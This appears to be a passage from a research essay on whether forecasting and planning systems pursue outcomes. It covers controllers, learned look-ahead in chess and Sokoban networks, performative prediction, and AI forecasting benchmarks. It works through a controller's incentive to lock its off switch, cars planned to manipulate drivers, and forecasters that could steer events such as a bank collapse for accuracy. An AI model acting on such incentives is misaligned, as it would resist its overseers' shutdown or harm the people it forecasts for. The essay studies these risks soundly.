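These controllers pursue outcomes, and the one in the data centre also passes the intervention test. It corrects its model whenever a prediction is off by more than twice the usual error, so it would probably change its commands if technicians rewired a fan. The Indiana controller has a fixed model and would adapt only after somebody refitted it.

Model-predictive controllers are weaker examples than weather models because they do pursue outcomes, and show only that this pursuit can be limited. The house controller optimizes one building's temperature and electricity use over the next 24 hours. Unless some part of the system models further ahead than the cost function covers, it does not support the claim that long-range modelling is possible without distant goals.

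Forecasts can supply that part. If somebody gave the Indiana controller a ten-day weather forecast, it would use only the first day, because its objective doesn't depend on the other nine. *Forecast and Model Predictive Control of Distributed Energy Resource Aggregators* (2026) combines a forecaster and a controller in a design for balancing a power grid, tested on Californian demand data. The forecaster predicts demand over several time horizons but chooses no actions, and the controller decides how to use resources such as batteries. If engineers keep the two separate, they can extend the forecasts further into the future without extending the controller's objective.

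### People as disturbances

The modelled states of the server floor and the house don't include an operator or an off switch. Rawlings and his co-authors describe disturbances as the unmodelled effects of the environment, so a person's interference with these controllers counts as a disturbance.

The controller may still oppose that person, even though it has no variable for them. Suppose a worker in the reactor example adds one degree of heat every minute. The measured excess settles at 3.5 degrees, and the controller with an unlimited window responds with 1.7 degrees of cooling a minute. By Nate Soares's behavioural test, it counts as wanting a cool reactor. But if the worker cuts the controller's power, the controller will have done nothing to prevent this, because none of its plans included it.

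The missing switch and the short window could each explain this harmlessness, and the reactor example can separate their effects. Suppose an engineer adds the switch to the model, the excess is 10 degrees, and an operator is about to turn the controller off. The value of staying on is the cost of doing nothing for N steps minus the cost of the best plan. It is 0 for N = 1, 13 for N = 2, 81 for N = 3, 261 for N = 4 and about 7,800 for N = 10. If the controller could lock the switch at a cost of 50, it would do so with any window of three steps or more.

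A short window therefore reduces the incentive to avoid being switched off, while leaving the switch out of the model removes it at every window length. A short window is also unreliable protection because a terminal cost can increase the incentive again. With a terminal cost of 6.86x², the one-step controller would value avoiding a single minute switched off at about 400.

### Cars that model other drivers

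Self-driving cars are a more realistic case, since some of their planners include people in their models. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a car that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and is rewarded for slowing down a human driver. Its model predicts that the driver will yield if the car merges in front, so the car merges. The paper says that such a robot selects actions that "manipulate the user". *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) reports that similar behaviour, which engineers usually write by hand, began to emerge from planning with a model of the person.

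A model-predictive controller can choose plans for their effect on people only if its model predicts how people will respond to those plans. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) contrasts its method with an older one called "predict then plan", which forecasts what the driver will do and holds that forecast fixed while the car chooses its path. The car's path may still affect the driver, but the planner can't choose a path for that effect, because its model predicts the same driver behaviour for every path. The newer method predicts the driver's response to each candidate path, so the planner can compare paths by those responses.

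The house controller also plans in the older way. It uses the weather and the time of day to predict how much heat occupants and appliances will give off, so no heating plan can change what it expects the occupants to do. If its model included a link from indoor temperature to whether people go out, a 24-hour window would be long enough for it to save electricity by making the house unpleasant at midday so that people leave. The penalty for discomfort might not outweigh the saving.

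Much of the bounded behaviour of these controllers thus depends on which effects of their actions the model includes. The planning window limits how long an action's effects have to reduce the controller's cost, so a car that plans a few seconds ahead gains nothing from winning a driver's trust over months unless its terminal cost rewards that trust. Within those seconds, it can still make the driver give way. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) starts from a car that computes how the driver will respond to each plan and how much that response will inconvenience the driver. It keeps the window and the driver model unchanged and adds the driver's inconvenience to the car's own cost.

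## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

Chess engines and controllers look ahead because programmers gave them a search routine. If training can produce look-ahead inside a network, a system could calculate possible futures even though its code contains no search.

Researchers have studied whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, a freely available chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, looks ahead internally. They removed the engine's tree search and kept the part of the network that gives each legal move a probability. On its own, this part reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It may play this well because it has learned a huge number of patterns, such as that knights are usually well placed when they attack two pieces, or because it calculates what would follow each move.

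### Patching, ablation and probes

The network passes a position through 15 layers. Each of the 64 squares has its own list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Components called attention heads move information between squares, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square takes from every other. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

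Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares where pieces would land. To test this, they needed positions that are hard to solve by recognizing patterns. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White's knight moves to g6, a Black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. These studies count half-moves, so the rook's move is the third.

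Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the activations in one place. The researchers changed a puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the full network preferred a different move but the weaker one hardly reacted. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed puzzle. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 percent to 37.

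Ablation sets part of a network to zero to test what depends on it. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single attention weight linking those two squares, one of about 1.5 million in the network, and the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a particular kind of piece can move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do on its new square.

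A probe is a small separate model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues' probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square in 92 percent of puzzles. On a copy of Leela with random parameters, the same kind of probe was correct in 15 percent, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. Because a probe can also read information that the network never uses, the patching and ablation results are needed to show that Leela uses this information.

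The puzzles are a biased sample. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it didn't test whether the network compares lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined look-ahead over more moves and along more than one line of play. Probes found information about the fifth and seventh moves (the player's own third and fourth), but accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. The mechanism also varied with puzzle type. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed, and much less when all three moves landed on different squares.

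To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz chose 609 puzzles with two roughly equal continuations. Patching the third-move square of one continuation often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as expected if it compares where the two lines lead. Cruz acknowledges that these methods can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

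### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's network learned from an earlier version's searches, so its training data already reflected look-ahead. Sokoban networks are a stronger test because they learn from rewards alone. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network built without a model of the game or a search routine. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They used probes to predict, from the activations for each square, which direction the network would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.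 The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when one turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one.

The researchers then changed the network's plans by altering activations in its third layer. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the activations to favour the long one. This succeeded in 98.8 percent of attempts when the plan concerned the network's own walking route and in 80.6 percent when it concerned a box's route. Alterations based on random probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra time to calculate.

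Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted the network's box movements on harder levels up to 50 steps in advance with over 90 percent accuracy. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles before a move it cannot undo. Each step loses 0.1 points and finishing a level gives 10, so a short detour raises the total score if it prevents a fatal mistake. The plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers found no sign that the network scores several plans and picks the best, but they had little confidence in this negative result.

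*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the procedure in the network's parameters. In one group of activations, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Other groups represent the other directions. Parameters connecting these groups extend a route square by square, which amounts to a partial model of the rules. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the route and lets another route take over. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker, so no part of the network has to score each plan. The researchers found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they trained separately.

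Training can thus produce look-ahead that nobody specified, so a system may look ahead even if its code contains no search routine. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second, more conventional type of network. The training task is a better guide to whether a network looks ahead than its architecture is. In Sokoban, a bad move may be impossible to undo, and Leela was trained to agree with a search. These findings are more relevant to language models trained on rewards than to weather models, which choose no actions. Bush and colleagues compare their network's revised plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

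### Solved in the middle, lost at the end

A network's internal look-ahead does not always determine its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network output a different one. In 45.6 percent of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

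The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles, and patching its landing square again had an unusually large effect. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the calculation, since 87.3 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Using handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish, they found that the late layers had a stronger preference than the earlier ones for moves that protected the king or reduced the opponent's threats.

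They then steered the network, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it runs. The pattern that put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 gained and 129 lost. This supports the explanation, but the steering did more than undo an override, since it also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward attacking moves, so some of the gain may come from a general shift towards attack. The final layer still improves play overall. In a tournament between the layers, stopping one layer early gave a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the whole network.

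When Sandmann and colleagues reran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move. Training would therefore have rewarded the right answer, so the objective did not cause the forgetting. Such positions had probably never come up in training.

A later Leela network shows a similar hesitation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its calculations down into features, patterns that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a friendly pawn. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. When the researchers suppressed the feature for White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 percent. They concluded that the network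 had given too much weight to defence. This result comes from a single position, but in their wider measurements, the features that mattered most for the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7 percent on average, which also suggests that it evaluates candidate moves largely separately.

These results make it hard to infer from look-ahead that a network pursues outcomes. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's has an output that estimates who will win. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's chosen move. In those puzzles, a system that picked moves by comparing its estimates of the resulting positions would have preferred the winning move to the one the network chose.

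Training scored the network on matching the earlier version's search, not on winning. Predicting a player that looks ahead may require looking ahead, so the network's knowledge of the third move could serve accurate prediction rather than an attempt to win. The evidence for pursuit is stronger for the Sokoban network, because its training rewarded finishing levels and changing its plan changes its actions. Even there, the outcome it pursues lies within one level.

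### What the methods miss in general models

Look-ahead is unusually easy to find in networks that play chess and Sokoban. A puzzle has a known best line, and both networks store information about a square in a predictable place, so researchers know what to look for and where. They lack both aids when a language model answers a question about trade policy, because there is no single correct continuation and no board.

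Researchers have found short plans in language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans over a single line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some models represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, planned on some tasks and improvised on others with no clear rule, and sometimes planned towards wrong answers.

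These plans concern the next few words, and the models are much smaller or older than the strongest ones of 2026. None of the studies shows whether a general model has aims about events outside its text. Even for short plans, information that can be read from inside a network may not affect its output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about a coming plan in all three families of language models it tested, but whether that information drove the output depended on a model's size and architecture.

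Failing to find a plan in a network would be weak evidence that none exists, because a network can store similar information in several places. In the chess position that Lin and colleagues studied, the checkmate depended on a bishop's support. They cut the links through which three features carried that support to the mating square, and the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. When they instead subtracted twice those features' contribution, it fell to 0.7 percent. Similarly, Cruz's probes could decode the opponent's replies even where patching showed no clear effect.

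## Theory of forecasts that change what they forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) contrasted predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit, with a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent. In his invented example, set in 1932, the rumour leads depositors to queue in growing numbers to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton called such a rumour a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a footnote he named the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prediction turns out false.

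Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a counterfactual test, under which the rumour caused the failure if the bank would have survived had its depositors believed it was sound. He also requires that some of the people involved mistake the cause, as depositors do when they take the failure as proof that the bank was insolvent all along. A forecaster whose forecast set off the run can make the same mistake, because the forecast came true and the record alone would not show whether the forecaster had foreseen the failure or caused it.

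Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. It can occur even if nobody publishes the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender therefore charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. Researchers have measured such effects in the field, but the theory began with the question of whether a forecast can be correct if people react to it.

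### Can a public forecast be correct?

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. People react to a published forecast, and if the forecaster corrects for their reactions and publishes the new version, they react to that too, so the corrections never end. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought this obstacle applied to predictions about society in general.

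Two papers answered this objection in 1954 by proving that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Herbert Simon's paper was about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about prices.

Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and she loses half a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster announces 52, she gets 51. If the pollster announces 51, she gets 51.5. But if the pollster announces 51⅓, she loses two-thirds of a point and gets 51⅓, so the forecast is correct.

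Let R(p) be the result that follows when a forecaster announces p. A forecast is self-consistent, or still correct once announced, if

p = R(p)

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives two conditions that together guarantee such a forecast exists. The quantity must stay within limits, as a vote share does, and R must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. For a single quantity, a graph of the result against the forecast shows why. If both run from 0 to 100 percent, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where result and forecast are equal, and ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the line. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many quantities at once.

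The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster reaches a correct forecast through successive corrections, provided that these converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. The election example shows that a correct forecast can exist even when the corrections don't converge. If each announced point above 50 loses the candidate 1.5 points instead of half a point, and each point below 50 gains her 1.5, announcing 52 leads to 49, announcing 49 leads to 53.5, and announcing 53.5 leads to 46.75. Each forecast misses by more than the last, but a forecast of 50.8 would still be correct.

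The theorem does not provide a way to find this number. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. His own model distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. He finds that when nearly everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not, because the announcement determines what people do.

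### When reactions jump

Critics have mostly attacked the continuity condition. In a letter defending his book *Impossibility*, John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors consider continuous reactions too unrealistic for the 1954 result to apply often, although economists built the theory of rational expectations on it.

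This matters more when more people switch at the same forecast. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the total moves in steps of one vote, and some forecast will be almost exactly right. The problem is serious when a single rule decides many cases. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a threshold.

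Suppose students get help only if their forecast chance of graduating is below 50 percent, and one student has a 70 percent chance with help and a 45 percent chance without it. No single number is a correct forecast for this student, because any number below 50 percent is too low once the student gets help, and any number of 50 percent or more is too high without it.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising, however abruptly people react. In the example, the forecaster could announce 49.9 percent for a random fifth of such students and 50 percent for the rest. Then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50 percent graduate, which nearly matches the average forecast. An algorithm can learn the forecasts from observed outcomes without knowing R, and quadrupling the number of outcomes roughly halves the remaining error.

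This is a weaker kind of correctness than Simon's. Among the students with a forecast of 49.9 percent, 70 percent would graduate, compared with only 45 percent of the rest. The algorithms that Perdomo applies guarantee accuracy only under checks that treat almost equal forecasts almost alike. The randomisation also decides which students get help.

A theorem in *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also limits the original result. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

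### A bank with three correct forecasts

Continuity guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. Suppose that a bank's chance of failing after a forecaster announces p is

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³)

If the forecaster announces no risk, the bank still has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the forecaster announces certain failure, most depositors leave and the chance rises to 90 percent. In between, the curve is S-shaped, because a few worried depositors do little harm but a crowd does a lot. The forecast is right when R(p) = p, which has three solutions, about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. The forecaster could announce any of them, but the bank would probably survive after the first and probably fail after the last.

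Perdomo and colleagues supply terms for comparing such forecasts. Let θ be a model's parameters and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a case Z. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people use the model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk:

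θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the cases that arise from its own use, compared with what other models would score on those same cases:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A search for the optimum evaluates each candidate model in the world that candidate would create, while a test for stability evaluates every candidate in the world created by the model being tested.

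For the bank, the model is a single number p and the loss is the Brier score, so

PR(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p²

The stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones, because the best forecast for a bank that fails with probability R(p) is R(p). The table also includes the two optimal forecasts.

| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score | Self-consistent? |
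|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.097 | No |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | 0.097 | No |

The forecasts of 14.6 and 85.4 percent have the same score, so scoring for accuracy does not favor a bank that probably survives over one that probably fails. The optimal forecasts are wrong, but they score better because they make the outcome easier to predict. Announcing a 3.2 percent risk of failure understates the danger by a factor of three, which keeps depositors calm. Announcing 96.8 percent scores equally well by making failure more certain.

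### When repeated retraining converges

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. They fit a model, deploy it, collect the cases that follow and fit it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the strength of the feedback, meaning how far the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which means that changing the forecast by one point must always change the result by less than one point.

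For the bank, ε is the steepest slope of R, which is 1.2 at p = 0.5, so the condition fails. Each retraining replaces p with R(p). If the first announced forecast is 40 percent, the next ones are about 38, 36, 34 and 31 percent, and after fifteen rounds the forecast is 15 percent. If the first forecast is 60 percent, the sequence mirrors this one and ends near 85 percent. Retraining still converges, but the result depends on the first forecast. If the depositors reacted half as strongly, with 0.4 in place of 0.8 in the formula, the steepest slope would be 0.6. The only self-consistent forecast would be about 11 percent, and retraining would reach it from any starting point.

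Without the condition, retraining can also fail to settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens if its forecast is below one half and does not happen otherwise, as if all drivers avoided a road whenever a jam seemed likely. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. No stable forecast exists, and the best forecast is exactly one half, which scores 0.25.

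Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak. Under certain conditions on the loss, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. For the bank, this limit is 2.4, which is uninformative because forecasts lie between 0 and 1. For a forecast that hardly anybody acts on, ε is near 0 and the two models nearly coincide. Because a neural network's loss is not strongly curved in its parameters, *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the retraining theory in terms of the network's predictions.

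### Where something like a goal can enter

The forecast affects what happens to the bank, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Two things could make the forecaster's output depend on which future that output would cause.

The rule that picks among self-consistent forecasts can give a program an aim. Suppose a program is given R, finds the self-consistent forecasts 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, and must print one of them. If its engineers told it to print the forecast under which the bank is most likely to survive, the program would be pursuing the bank's survival. Few people would object to that aim, but they would disagree about which outcome a program should favor when forecasting an election or a war.

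A rule for choosing among self-consistent forecasts can strongly affect an outcome without mentioning it. If the program always announces the lowest self-consistent number and a user asks for the chance that the bank fails, it announces 0.146, and the bank probably survives. If the user asks instead for the chance that the bank survives, the self-consistent answers are again 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. The program again announces 0.146, and the bank probably fails. Rewording the question reverses the program's effect on the bank, so the program is not aiming at either result, but the effect is as large as if it were.

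The score could also reward good forecasts in each self-consistent future and add a small bonus for simple or confident answers, but the bonus would then determine whether the bank fails. Some designers propose avoiding the choice by reporting all the self-consistent forecasts. Readers would still react to that report, so the forecaster would also need to model their reaction.

Optimising through the feedback is the other route. For the bank, the full derivative of performative risk is

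PR′(p) = 2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first term moves the forecast towards the true chance. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the bank and corresponds to the term dx/dθ, which was zero when GraphCast trained on past weather. At the self-consistent forecast of 0.146, the first term is zero but the second is 0.42, so lowering the forecast lowers the score. At 0.854 the second term is −0.42, so raising the forecast lowers the score. The second term pushes the forecast towards whichever extreme is nearer. This creates pressure to make the world predictable, but does not favour survival or failure as such.

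In the bank example, the two optima tie exactly because the curve is symmetrical. Suppose panic is slightly more damaging, so that a forecast of certain failure raises the true chance to 97 percent instead of 90. Announcing near-certain failure then scores about 0.03, which is better than the score of about 0.097 for announcing a risk near zero. A forecaster that optimised its score through the feedback would announce failure and cause the collapse of a bank that otherwise had a 90 percent chance of surviving. The score places no value on the bank's health, so the forecaster would pursue the collapse as a means to accuracy.

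Perdomo (2025) concludes that a good predictor must actively steer the data. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 50 percent, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster that randomises between 50 percent and slightly more passes all continuous checks but scores 0.25, the worst available score, whereas announcing 0 or 100 percent scores 0.01.

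His conclusion follows if the purpose of a forecast is a low score or a better result, as when a hospital predicts disease to prevent it. For someone who wants a predictor without goals, the forecaster that scores 0.25 has the desired property, and its poor score is the drawback. Perdomo notes in passing that one could also choose a loss of −y, which rewards a higher outcome regardless of the forecast's accuracy. Minimising performative risk then becomes an ordinary search for the output with the best consequences, as in a controller.

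In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case, loan applicants change their records to suit a lender's model. The performatively optimal model is the best choice for a lender that moves first and anticipates the applicants' responses. A self-driving car that predicts how another driver will respond to each path it could take has the same advantage over other road users. Repeated retraining resembles older car planners, which take the other driver's behaviour as given.

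### Which training set-ups steer

Whether a forecaster steers depends on how people train and select it. The simplest set-up for the bank is to train the model once on records from years in which nobody published forecasts. If 10 percent of similar banks failed in those years, the model announces 10 percent. The true chance then becomes 12 percent, so the forecast is slightly wrong. Its expected score is 0.108, which is better than the score of the self-consistent forecast of 0.146, because understating the risk happens to calm depositors. Training did not select the forecast for that effect, since the records existed before the announcement.

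Repeated retraining responds to the forecast's effects, so it can pass the test of adapting when those effects change, but it does not seek a lower performative risk. If the developers start with the optimal forecast of 0.032, retraining moves it to 0.102, then 0.123 and eventually 0.146, and the performative risk rises from 0.097 to 0.125. This happens because the program fits each batch of outcomes as if they were fixed, and so uses only the first term of the derivative. The future it ends in depends on the first forecast, so whoever chooses that forecast can choose the future, even though the retraining has no preference.

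Online calibration algorithms, which adjust each forecast based on past errors, behave similarly. Perdomo (2025) finds that they tend towards stability rather than optimality. He uses one called K29, which chooses its next forecast by binary search for a point where a weighted sum of past errors is zero. If there are several such points, the search order determines which one it finds.

A forecaster starts to steer outcomes when training or selection compares how different forecasts score after people have reacted to them. Reinforcement learning does this if developers deploy the forecasts, wait for the outcomes and use the Brier score as the reward. A program also does this if it learns a model of R and uses that model to calculate how changing the forecast would change the error. Perdomo and colleagues point out that one can restate any problem of this kind as reinforcement learning.

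Ordinary product testing can have the same effect. Suppose a company publishes one version's forecasts for some banks and another version's forecasts for others, and keeps the version with the better live score. If one version announces 14.6 percent and the other 3.2 percent, the company will tend to keep the one that understates the risk. Their expected scores differ by 0.028, which is small compared with the random variation in individual results, so the company would need about 700 forecasts from each version before the difference reached two standard errors. A widely used forecasting system could produce that many quickly. Even if the company retrained both versions every month on fixed records, which creates no pressure to steer, choosing between them once a year would introduce that pressure.

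## Field studies and simulations of forecast feedback

A mathematical example of a failing bank shows how a forecast could change the outcome it predicts, and how some training methods would reward a forecaster for causing that change. Field studies can measure how large such effects are in practice, and simulations can test which training methods lead forecasters to exploit them. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to forecasting models, which often make predictions about the people who read their output.

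### Building and scoring a forecaster

A statistical forecaster is a formula fitted to records. To predict whether a hospital patient will return within a month, a developer collects past patients' ages, diagnoses and test results, along with whether each one returned, and adjusts the weight of each item until the formula's probabilities match what happened as closely as possible. A time-series model is fitted the same way to earlier values of the quantity it predicts, such as monthly unemployment.

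Forecasters built on language models start from a general model and add a procedure for finding information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes Cassi AI's system, which led the institute's benchmark at the time. The system splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and sets the final probability. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the startup Mantic gives its system paywalled data that the large AI companies' public models can't easily reach, and that its competitor Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide whom to include.

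Most tests use the Brier score. Someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a version for questions with K possible answers, in which giving every answer the same probability scores 1 − 1/K. For two answers that is 0.5, because this version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

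### Programs against skilled humans

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which they distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

By late 2026, the best programs were about as accurate as superforecasters. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters' median forecast. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. However, the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so comparing them with programs on newer questions depends on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment objects to this outdated human baseline in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest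 because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for that autumn.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem with the benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's price, which works as a probability. A program that copied this price would have outscored 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. None of the 527 beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters only as good as the price would appear to beat it at the usual 5 percent threshold.

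Live contests compare AI systems with people forecasting at the same time, not with an old human baseline. On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in another contest on the same platform, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which was far from statistically significant. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

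Most questions in these contests are about whether an event will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) treats conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, as an open problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts consulted for the article still placed the systems below top superforecasters.

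This weakness matters for feedback because "What will happen if we announce 80 percent?" is a conditional question about the forecaster's own output. A program that answers such questions poorly would struggle to steer events by predicting the effects of its forecasts. It could still learn to steer them if training rewarded forecasts that happened to have useful effects.

### Closed questions and open ones

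Developers can train a forecaster on past events, which *Forecast-Dojo* provides for this purpose. The agent can search a collection of documents and run code before it gives its probabilities, but the environment withholds the outcome and the market's probabilities. In the tests, each agent forecast 230 held-out events, four times for every forecast date. Startups also rerun their systems on snapshots of old data, which is possible because a bot's memory, unlike a human's, can be wiped.

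If a program is trained in 2026 to forecast a 2024 election, the training can't reward it for influencing the result, because the election is already over. Similarly, training GraphCast on weather data from 1987 can't reward it for changing that weather.

The drawback of this method is leakage, in which information about the outcomes reaches the program. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on resolved questions, because many of the studies behind them report possible leakage. A document may carry the wrong date, or the language model may have read the result during its original training. Leakage makes a forecaster look better than it is, but it does not reward influencing events, because the forecaster only has to remember how they turned out.

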